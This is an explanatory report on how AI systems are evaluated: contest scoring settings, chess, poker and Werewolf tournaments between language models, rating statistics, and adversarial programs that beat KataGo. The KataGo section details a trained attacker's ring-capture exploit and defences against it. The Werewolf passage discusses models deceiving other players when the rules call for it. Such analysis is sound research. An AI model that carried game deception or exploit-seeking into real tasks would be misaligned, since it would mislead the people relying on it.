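The largest measured effect came from raising a limit on tool use. An evaluation on the programming puzzles of Project Euler let models run code up to 20 times per problem, which was enough for the models of September 2025. Months later, a user pointed out that some open models seemed to be scoring lower than they should. Those models were repeatedly coming close to the limit, and raising it to 200 doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%. Closed models gained less because they had followed the instruction to use few calls more closely.

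Other cases involved settings that a reader of the final scores would never see:

- Early services that hosted OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models ignored the setting for reasoning effort and always ran them at medium. The team noticed because it could not reproduce OpenAI's figures, and then ran the models on its own machines.
- The service for the Chinese model GLM cut off requests that stayed idle for several minutes, so the model failed on problems that needed long thought.
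- Claude Opus 4.6 kept hitting its token limit on hard problems until the team switched on a parameter that Anthropic's software warned against using.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in the required box, however detailed the instructions. The team now sends a follow-up message to any model that makes this mistake.
- A fault in the code tool reported running times close to zero for every C++ program. Gemini 3 Pro noticed, concluded that its programs were being stopped early, and began running C++ through Python instead. Few answers were affected.

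Several of these faults did the most damage on hard problems, which matter most in a contest. Claude Opus 4.6 matched its developer's near-perfect AIME score even with the wrong setting, and the fault showed only on a harder set of problems. Reproducing a published score on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model is running properly. But when the prompt told Gemini 3 Flash to "think step by step", it failed some fairly easy problems while doing well on harder ones.

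Dekoninck and colleagues now investigate discrepancies between their scores and the developer's. This is sensible, but it mostly catches scores that are too low, because developers have little reason to complain about scores that are too high.

The cause of a gap between two scores is sometimes unknown. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, on the first attempt. Epoch AI ran the same model with its own software and measured 11%. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post from early 2025, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software, more computation or a different selection of problems, but said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. The threefold difference between the two scores is larger than many of the differences between rival models.

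The choice of coding harness, the program that lets a model write and run code on a computer, made less difference. MathArena has run models inside these harnesses since August 2026. Dekoninck and colleagues tried three of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored between 40.4% and 42.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 45.3% and 48.1% with four harnesses. Each range amounts to a handful of answers. All these harnesses did much the same job, giving the model a workspace and letting it work on the problem. Huang and Yang's pipeline is also software around a model, but it made a large difference because it added thinking time and repeated checks. The comparison also leaves out games, where the harness has to enforce the rules of play.

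### The price of a gold medal

Extra effort costs money, but a model that costs more to run can still score lower. In MathArena's 2025 test, one run through the six IMO problems cost about $54 with GPT-5, $108 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $132 with Grok 4, which had the lowest score of the three.

A year later, Cline reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash had earned a gold-medal score for 12 cents. Cline sent the problems directly to the model, which had no special olympiad training. Taken at face value, the result is nearly twice GPT-5's 2025 score at about 1/450 of the price. The exact ratio means little, because the problems and marking were different and Cline used the result to promote open models.

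It is easier to believe that effort can partly make up for a weaker model, and that each new generation of models reduces the effort required. On the 2026 exam, Claude Opus 5 earned full marks with a small fraction of the tokens that Nvidia's weaker model needed for gold. A gold medal won with a large search one year may therefore be a reasonable guide to what an ordinary user can get cheaply a year or two later.

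### Best effort or a fixed budget

There are two defensible ways to report what a model can do in a contest, and they answer different questions.

Best achievable performance is the highest score that anyone can get from the model, using whatever tools, number of attempts and method of choosing among answers work best. It shows whether the model has the ability at all, for instance when a user has plenty of money and time. A success shows that the model can solve those problems, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because someone may find a better method, as Huang and Yang did for models that had fallen short of bronze.

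Performance at a fixed budget shows which system does more with the same resources. It is the right standard for ranking models, and a better guide to what an ordinary user will get. On four final-answer contests in 2025, Balunovic and colleagues measured 91.3% for GPT-5 and 90.6% for Grok 4 Fast. One attempt at a contest cost $4.83 on average with GPT-5 and $0.18 with Grok 4 Fast. The scores alone slightly favor GPT-5, but the price of one GPT-5 attempt would cover more than 25 attempts with Grok 4 Fast.

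It is hard to decide which resource a fixed budget should limit. An equal number of hours favours whoever has the most chips, and Nvidia used up to 760 in its IOI run. An equal number of tokens gives a large model more computation, because it uses more for each token. Money is the most practical measure for a buyer, but prices change, and a developer's internal model may not have a price. An equal budget can also be too small. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that their 20-call limit was fair because it applied to every model, but it measured whether a model could solve a problem within 20 calls, which was not what they wanted to know.

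Since rankings can reverse as effort increases, the most informative report gives scores at several levels of spending, as OpenAI did for o1. Short of that, a claim about best achievable performance needs to disclose:

- the exact version of the model, and whether outsiders can use it;
- the prompts, hints, tools and other models involved;
- how many attempts the system made at each problem, how many it submitted, and who or what chose them;
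- anything people did during the run;
- the total computation or cost, even if there was no limit;
- other runs on the same contest, including the failures.

The version tested matters because it may not be the one on sale. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse on the foundation's ARC-AGI puzzle tests than the earlier preview had.

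For a claim about performance at a fixed budget, the list is a little different:

- the limit and its unit, chosen before the run;
- what counts towards it, including discarded drafts, judging and revision;
- the model's settings, and whether they follow the developer's advice;
- how often the system ran into the limit;
- the average over repeated runs, with the number of runs, instead of the best one.

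The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a competition for school students, set up a separate track for AI models in August 2026. Its rules (IOAI, 2026) require entrants to declare any internet access, code execution, search tools, multiple agents, private tools and human-written prompts. Entrants are also expected to publish the time, cost and tokens they used, partly so that the organisers can break ties. People may start a run and restart a failed service, but may not correct the answers. An organisation may enter at most three models, only one of them internal, so it cannot enter dozens of variants and report only the best result. Awards go only to models whose results the jury can reproduce, which excludes private models.

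The track limits each entry to six hours a day and 50 submissions per problem, but sets no limit on computation. It therefore tests the best achievable performance, with the cost disclosed. Its main weakness is that IOAI planned to publish each model's percentile among the AI entrants but not its individual score, so readers can learn how much a team spent but not how many points its model earned.

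## Tournaments between AI systems and the ratings they produce

A percentile like the one IOAI planned to publish depends on who else entered, and so does every tournament result. A chess player scores fewer points against better opponents, whereas an olympiad paper is equally hard whoever sits it. Tournament organisers therefore convert results into ratings, which should let them compare players who faced different opponents.

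### The exhibition and the ranking behind it

Google launched Game Arena in August 2025 with a three-day chess exhibition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. Eight general-purpose language models entered: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi k2. They played knockout matches of up to four games and needed 2.5 points to advance, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. The models received the position as text and replied with a move, without a chess engine or other tools. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move (Pinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*).

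All four quarter-finals ended 4–0. Kimi k2 lost every game to o3 within eight moves because it ran out of attempts at a legal move. It played well while it could follow standard openings, then made mistakes about where the pieces were or how they move. Grok 4 played the best chess of the day, in Pinhata's view, and looked like the favourite.

o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4. Grok 4 lost its queen repeatedly, according to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. In *LLM chess*, the chess columnist Luke McShane (2025) called the standard of play "woeful" and printed a game from the final in which o3 also gave away its queen, on move 12. Grok 4 blundered its own queen four moves later, and o3 won.

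Kaggle based its ranking on at least 40 games between every pair of models, mostly played off camera, rather than on the bracket, according to a statement in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). Google had announced more than a hundred games per pair. Eight models make 28 pairs, so the ranking used at least 1,120 games, while the exhibition had room for about 32. The ranking had the same top two models as the bracket, with o3 at an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 at 1395.

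### How much a few games can tell

Arpad Elo devised the rating formula for chess, and it applies to two players in the same way as it applied earlier to a contestant and a programming problem. A player rated $g$ points above the opponent has an expected score per game of $1/(1+10^{-g/400})$, with a draw counting as half a win. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 0.64.

Suppose two models 100 points apart play a four-game match with no draws. The weaker one wins each game with probability 0.36. It wins the match if it takes three or four games:

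$$4(0.36)^3(0.64) + (0.36)^4 \approx 0.14$$

The match ends 2–2 with probability

$$6(0.36)^2(0.64)^2 \approx 0.32$$

So the better model wins outright only about 55% of the time. If one extra game settles each tie, its chance of advancing rises to 75%. It must win three matches in a row to win a knockout tournament, so if every opponent is 100 points weaker, it wins the tournament only 42% of the time.

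If the ranking is right, chance played a smaller part in the final. o3 is rated 291 points above Grok 4, which gives it an expected score of 84% per game. Assuming no draws, it would win all four games of a match about half the time.

Longer matches narrow the uncertainty, but slowly. For $n$ games between equal players, again without draws, the standard error of the estimated rating gap is

$$SE = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

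With 40 games, the standard error is 55 points, so the 95% interval is about ±108. Two equal players will finish 25–15 or further apart roughly 15% of the time, and a 25–15 score implies a rating gap of 89 points. The hundred games that Google first announced would have narrowed the interval to ±68.

A full ranking is more precise than this because it also uses indirect evidence. If o3 beats Gemini easily and Grok beats Gemini only narrowly, that suggests o3 is stronger than Grok. With eight equally strong models and 40 games per pair, using all the results halves the error on each rating gap, to about ±54 points. But the indirect evidence is valid only if a single number can describe each model's strength.

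### What the single number leaves out

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change its predictions. A rating of 1500 therefore has no meaning until someone ties the scale to a known player or group.

The formula also fails when results form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. All three average 50%, so they get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even game for every pair. More games would not correct this error.

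Such cycles do occur among game-playing programs. Researchers trained a program that beats KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. DeepMind designed the training of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, partly to address the same problem. A program that trains only against its latest opponent can lose the ability to beat older ones, so AlphaStar trained against a league of past and present versions.

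Evidence suggests that the problem is milder for language models, which seem to have several partly separate skills. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* describes each model by a small set of skills instead of one. It uses about 38,000 matches in 30 games, played by 57 models and some human players. Ratings from a single game can also fit the results badly, as they did for o3 against a chess engine.

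### Three ratings for o3

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rated o3 at 758, more than 900 points below Kaggle's estimate. The test grew out of an attempt to make language models play one another. Saplin, who recalls that the first prompts never produced a finished game, replaced one side with a program that picks legal moves at random. In the published version, more than 50 models first play this program, and the best go on to play Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength.

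*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) bases a third rating on games among language models, a program that plays random moves, and Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players.

| | Game Arena | Kolasani and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of o3 | 1686 | 758 | 1948 |
| Opponents | Seven other language models | Dragon at six strengths | Language models, Maia-1100, random mover |
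| Games by o3 | At least 280 | 197 | 28 |
| Information | Position as text | Board and legal moves on request; no earlier moves | Position as text; last ten moves |
| Scale | Estimated human rating | Chess.com, through the engine's levels | Its own, starting at 1500 |

The highest rating, o3's 1948 in ChessArena, does not show how o3 would rate among human players. A player that moves at random is rated 1524 in ChessArena and −122 in Kolasani and colleagues' LLM Chess. Although o3's rating is higher in ChessArena, it is only 424 points above the random player there, compared with 880 in LLM Chess.

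Kaggle's rating of 1686 and Kolasani and colleagues' rating of 758 are harder to reconcile, because both are meant to be comparable to human ratings. (A rating of 758 is slightly above the Chess.com average of about 611.) Chance explains little of the difference, since the standard error formula gives an interval of about ±65 points for o3's 197 games.

Reasoning effort probably explains some of the gap. Kolasani and colleagues ran o3 on its low setting against the engine and mentioned higher settings mainly for smaller models. Against Dragon's weakest level, o4-mini scored 30% at low effort and 54% at medium, a gain of about 170 rating points. o3-mini gained about 300 points from the same change. If Game Arena let o3 reason for longer and o3 gained as much, that would explain between a fifth and a third of the gap.

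The harness also affects ratings. In LLM Chess, a model must use exact commands to get the board, get the legal moves, and submit its move. Under these rules, o4-mini scored 73% against the random mover. It scored 97% when the prompt included the board and the legal moves. The Elo formula converts this to a gain of about 400 points, although the figure is rough because it rests on 30 games and a score near the maximum. Grok 3 Mini gained only about 80 points from the same change. A harness can therefore change how models rank as well as their ratings.

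It can also help one model and hurt another. Removing the option to ask for legal moves cut Grok 3 Mini's score from 63% to 37%, but o4-mini's only from 95% to 87%. Game Arena gave no such help and still produced the higher rating for o3, so this difference probably narrowed the gap between the ratings.

That leaves the choice of opponents. Here are o3's scores against each level of the engine, next to the scores that the formula predicts for a player rated 758 with the black pieces:

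| Engine's rating | Actual score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 82% | 94% |
| 375 | 73% | 88% |
| 500 | 76% | 78% |
| 625 | 68% | 64% |
| 750 | 72% | 46% |
| 1375 | 3% | 2% |

The predicted scores fall steeply over the first five levels, but the actual scores hardly fall. If Kolasani and colleagues had used only the weakest level, they would have rated o3 at about 546. The fifth level alone would have given 948. Grok 3 Mini's results show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with its score dropping from 52% to 25% over five levels where the formula predicts a drop to 6%. Perhaps the engine's lower levels are closer in strength than their nominal ratings suggest, or perhaps the models lose some games through their own mistakes, whoever the opponent is. Either way, o3's rating of 758 is an average over the opponents the testers happened to choose.

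Effort, presentation and calibration could together explain most of the gap between 758 and 1686. To separate their effects, someone would have to change one at a time with the same model, and none of these projects did that for o3.

### A common opponent

Maia-1100 provides a check on the ratings from tournaments between AI systems, because thousands of people have played it. Its creators trained it on the games of weak amateurs. Its rating on the chess site Lichess is about 1600, a level Liu and colleagues describe as roughly average. It won all 44 of its games against seven language models, including eight against o3.

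If o3 played at 1686 and Maia at 1600, o3 would lose eight straight games about once in 2,300 tries. The two ratings may come from different human scales, and the two tests ran o3 under different conditions, but Kaggle's estimate still seems unlikely to hold outside Kaggle's own conditions.

The gap between Maia (2220) and o3 (1948) in ChessArena's ratings deserves just as much caution. When a player wins every game, the results put no upper limit on its rating. ChessArena's system, Glicko, still produces a finite number because it starts everyone at 1500 and moves each rating by a limited amount after a game. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the ratings from the Maia games alone, Maia's fell to 1979 and o3's to 1436, even though Maia's play was the same in both calculations.

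### Losing on the board and losing on format

A model can lose a chess game without being outplayed. In Liu and colleagues' tournament, 31% of the games ended because one side could not produce a legal move in the required format, 25% ended in checkmate, and the rest were draws. The random mover won 91 games, 87 of them by forfeit. Several language models ranked below the random mover.

Even o3 got the format wrong in 51% of its attempts at a move, while only 1.6% were illegal moves. Retries corrected most of these errors, but o3 still lost six games by forfeit, compared with seven by checkmate. A stricter limit on retries would have lowered its rating, and software that accepted its usual way of writing moves would have raised it, with no change in how well it played.

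LLM Chess shows the same thing more clearly. In its first 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, DeepSeek R1 lost 60% through errors in following instructions and none by checkmate. It scored 32% overall, but 79% in the twelve games it finished.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* makes this separation part of the rating itself:

$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{game ends properly}) \times P(\text{win} \mid \text{game ends properly})$$

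This is better than a single number, but the second factor can make a weak model look stronger than it is. The model has more chances to forfeit in long, complicated games, so the games it finishes may be the easy ones.

An experiment by Kolasani and colleagues avoids that bias. They had DeepSeek R1 and two copies of a smaller OpenAI model propose answers, and then GPT-4.1, which is good at following instructions, turned the proposals into a single command. Every game now reached a proper end, and the score against the random mover rose from 32% to 63%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced R1, the score rose from 42% to 79%. The OpenAI helpers scored below 50% on their own, so most of the gain must have come from chess ability that R1 and Gemini already had but could not reliably turn into valid commands.

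A model can also lose without being outplayed if it runs out of time. At high effort, o4-mini failed to answer in time in 14 of its 63 games against the two weakest levels of the engine. Kolasani and colleagues write that they counted these timeouts as losses, but the game totals in their results table add up only if the timeouts are excluded. Against the weakest level, o4-mini scored 61% in the table and would have scored 50% with the timeouts counted as losses.

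The tournament format doesn't fully explain the language models' weak results. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on single positions and chess puzzles, where one failed answer can't end a whole game. On the positions, o3 chose one of the engine Stockfish's top three moves 62% of the time, compared with 78% for Maia. It solved 56% of the puzzles, while Maia solved 75% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14%. So o3 was weaker than an average amateur at these tasks, but much stronger than the other language models.

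Whether forfeits should count depends on what the rating is meant to measure. They matter to someone who wants an assistant to run software unattended, because they show that it loses track of a simple command format. But anyone who cites a chess rating as evidence of strategic reasoning should exclude those games, or at least report them separately.

Training a model specifically on chess can also raise its rating. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, extra chess training, and its rating rose from 1335 to 1776, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1819. Elon Musk said before the exhibition final that his company, which makes Grok, had "spent almost no effort on chess". If developers start to train for Game Arena, a higher place there will be weaker evidence of general reasoning.

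### The standings in 2026

Play has improved considerably since the exhibition. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Kaggle's own chess ranking in early April 2026 with 1415 points, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 1314, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. These lower numbers do not show a decline from the 1686 that o3 received in 2025, because that rating was an estimate on a human scale and the new ones are points within Kaggle's pool. The 101-point lead is almost the same as the gap in the worked example above.

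Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings are quite different in other rankings. Doroshenko reported that it was rated 1869 on the AI Chess Leaderboard later that month, and ChessBenchLLM, a public ranking on the Lichess scale, lists it at 2178.

ChessBenchLLM anchors its rating scale more firmly than most. It tests the models against engines that have played thousands of games on Lichess, and it keeps those engines' ratings fixed. It sets the random mover at 400, the lowest rating Lichess allows. In late 2026, its highest-rated language model was Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, with 2243, or roughly 2130 on FIDE's scale. That would make it a strong club player, well above anything the 2025 tests found, though specialised engines need a rating of about 3000 to enter their own championship.

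The top places on that list are still very uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on 13 games, of which it won seven and lost five, and its 95% interval runs from 2038 to 2449. The same model has a lower rating at high effort, 2101, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude that longer thinking hurts its play. The leading models now produce legal moves at least 99.7% of the time, so forfeits distort these ratings far less than those from 2025.

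### Poker and the problem of luck

In February 2026 Google added two games with hidden information, poker and Werewolf, to Game Arena. According to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), chess is meant to test strategic reasoning and long-term planning, poker is meant to test how a model handles risk, and Werewolf is meant to test social skills.

The poker contest used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with no cap on bets. A player has to guess the opponent's hidden cards from the betting and decide how much to risk on the guess. The top eight models played a streamed tournament, and Kaggle published a separate leaderboard when it ended, as it had for chess.

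In poker, luck can hide a large difference in skill over tens of thousands of hands. In a 2015 match, four professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, then a leading program. They won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, detecting a margin a third as large would take nine times as many hands, or 720,000.

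Organisers can remove much of the luck. They can deal every hand twice with the players' cards swapped, so that both sides get the same cards. A method called AIVAT removes more of it by estimating how much each position is worth to a player and subtracting from the player's result any change in that value caused by a new card. These changes cancel out on average, so the correction favours neither side, and testers need about a tenth as many hands for the same confidence.

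A ranking by winnings has none of these protections. PokerBattle gave nine language models an imaginary $100,000 each and had them play at shared tables for five days. TechPlugged's *OpenAI's o3 beats Google, Meta, and Grok in an all-AI poker tournament* reported that o3 won with a profit of $36,691. The models played only thousands of hands, so luck could account for a good part of that profit. At a table with several players, a model may also finish first by taking the most money from the weakest player, even if it doesn't beat the second-best.

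### Werewolf and the problem of teammates

Werewolf is a party game played entirely through conversation. A few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, and the villagers must identify them and vote them out. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) calls it the platform's first team game and lists communication, teamwork and deduction from incomplete information among the skills the game tests.

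A model can win at Werewolf because its teammates played well, so one result reveals little about any single player. Testers have to mix the teams and roles over many games to judge an individual model. Foaster, which runs an independent Werewolf benchmark, also rates each model separately in each role, since a model may be good at spotting liars but poor at lying. Its first round had seven models and ten matches per pair. After ten matches between equally strong models, the uncertainty in their rating gap is about ±215 points, so the pairwise results would show only very large differences.

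Google's leaderboard uses what it calls an Equilibrium Rating instead of Elo. Methods of this kind come from game theory. They give more weight to the opponents that matter when all sides choose their strategies well, rather than averaging a player's results over everyone who entered. Adding ten copies of a weak model therefore does not raise the ratings of the players who beat it, and three players who beat one another in a circle receive equal ratings. This addresses two of Elo's weaknesses but makes the rating harder for an outsider to interpret.

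In early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and the Werewolf rankings. This is weak evidence that the two games draw on a common ability, because it comes from only two rankings and two related models. Google, which makes both models, also runs the platform that ranked them, but it publishes the harnesses, so others can repeat the games.

Kelly argues that Werewolf tests the skills AI assistants need to work with people and with one another in companies, and that it offers a safe way to study deception. The claim about deception is easier to accept, because a model that wins as a werewolf can mislead other players when the rules call for it. That is useful to know, even if it doesn't show whether the model would deceive anyone unprompted. The claim about workplace skills needs a comparison with real negotiations or teamwork, which Kelly doesn't offer. The players in these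 games are all language models, so a high rating may partly reflect how easily language models believe one another.

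## Champion programs under attack: what winning at one game leaves untested

Even a rating based on thousands of games measures a program only against the opponents it played, so it can hide serious weaknesses. Some programs built for a single game have outplayed the best humans and then lost to far weaker players.

### What people expected chess to prove

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. This was an early version of the view that a gold medal shows general ability. People who play chess well plan ahead and judge positions carefully, so a machine that played well would presumably do the same. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent,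 and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored them by criteria that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

Many people changed their view of chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 match. Hofstadter had already done so in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told The New York Times that chess had turned out not to require thought. Critics call this moving the goalposts, since any test can be declared irrelevant once a machine passes it. In this case the change was reasonable, because Deep Blue showed that fast search could replace whatever human champions do, which nobody could have known for certain in 1958.

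### One method for three games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, weakened the objection that game programs are narrow. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and learned by playing against itself. It also relied much less on fast search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the engine Stockfish. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a system could be both general and strong.

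But only the learning method was general. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the chess copy could not play shogi. The three games are also alike in having two players, no hidden information, exact rules and a clear result. A program can therefore play millions of games against itself and score each one correctly, which is impossible in most kinds of work. After AlphaZero, critics could no longer say that each game needed its own hand-built program, but they could still say that each trained player was good at only one game.

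### A weak program that beats a champion

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue.

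In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate its opponent. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it began with a random network and would have lost every game against a strong version, the researchers trained it first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

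The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go, so these wins were close to technicalities. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and this one found a real weakness in KataGo's play:

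1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Until late in the game, KataGo could save the ring of stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

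The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. With ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search for a billion steps on each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

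Yet the attacker is bad at Go. It opens poorly and immediately falls far behind, which doesn't matter if the opponent later gives away a huge group, but an ordinary player won't do that. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In those games it was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of a person's, which may have lost it some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

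### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go playing AI using a simple trick*. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

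Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and other players used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

A match in July 2026 shows how hard it is to beat KataGo by playing normally. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Shin mostly avoided fights and protected his initial lead, worth about 17 points. He needed two extra stones to win, while an amateur who knew KataGo's weakness could give it nine and still win. Part of that difference may come from improvements to KataGo between the two events.

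### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer soon began training the program against the ring attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version had won all 50 of its games against the original attacker, using only 32 search steps per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against this version, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move.

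Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again on later versions and tried two others. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training the defender against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new defender. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained a new attacker against each defence.

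| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training computation, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022) | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

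The last percentage is so high because the transformer had little training, not because it was hard to attack. It lost 2.5% of games at 512 steps even to the original attacker, which had never played against it. Since the transformer shares the weakness, the type of network is unlikely to be the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only opponents like itself may almost never see a large ring under attack.

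The defences made attacks harder. Against the arms-race defender, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defence made the program weaker against the original, undefended KataGo, to which it lost 66% of its games. Extra practice also left other weaknesses open. An attacker trained against the December 2023 version won 91% of games at 512 steps with a trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

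A network combining both types looked more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that it cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. KataGo's own training had shown that known attacks are easier to defend against than new ones, so this result is weak evidence of how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

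More recently, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) described a search method that finds situations in which other game-playing programs fail, without training an attacker. Nobody seems to have published a test of the ring attack on KataGo's 2026 networks. KataGo's latest major release supports transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that this alone would remove the weakness.

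### Average strength and the worst case

If a program faces opponent $o$ in a share $p(o)$ of its games and has an expected score of $s(o)$ against that opponent, a tournament estimates the average

$$\bar{s} = \sum_o p(o)\,s(o)$$

The worst case is $\min_o s(o)$, the program's lowest score against any opponent $o$. Suppose KataGo plays 1,000 opponents equally often, beats 999 of them every time, and scores 3% against the attacker. Its average is still 99.9%. More games against the same opponents would make this average more precise, but it still wouldn't show that one opponent nearly always wins.

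Tournament entrants try to play well, and good play does not lead to the positions that KataGo misjudges. Wang and colleagues point out that professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as they know nobody had exploited the weakness before. Elo ratings don't capture this weakness either. The attacking program scores 97.3% against KataGo, which by the Elo formula should place it about 620 points higher, yet it loses to beginners.

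KataGo is still far better than people at ordinary Go, and a player who uses it to analyse games can mostly rely on it. But the attack undermines the claim that a program this good must understand everything that weaker players understand. Average performance is the wrong measure for anyone who expects opponents to look for weaknesses, such as a bank using fraud-detection software.

### Human champions have weaknesses too

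Human champions also lose to opponents who prepare specially for them. In 2000 Vladimir Kramnik took Garry Kasparov's title without losing a game, partly by choosing a defence that Kasparov could not break down. But Kramnik was one of the best players in the world, and nobody has found a trick that lets a club player beat a human champion nine times out of ten.

Tseng and colleagues propose a test that makes this difference more precise. An observer who knows everything about the position picks moments in a game when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program for a move or two. If the person, without hindsight, would reliably turn a loss into a win, the program fails. KataGo fails badly because an amateur makes the right defensive move almost every time.

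A human champion can make an isolated blunder. In 2006 Kramnik, then world champion, was playing the program Deep Fritz when he overlooked a checkmate in one move that almost any club player would have seen. Nobody could make him repeat the mistake in the next game, whereas KataGo keeps losing in the same way until someone retrains it.

Comparing KataGo with human champions isn't entirely fair. An attacker can practise without limit against a fixed copy of the program, which no one has been able to do with a person. Human champions may have similar blind spots that stay hidden because nobody can search for them so thoroughly. But a human champion would notice a repeated trick and adapt, and a program could adapt too if it learned between games.

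### Opening the match to the public

Two other well-known programs won exhibition matches under restricted rules, then played against more people. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes and banned items that let a player control several units at once.

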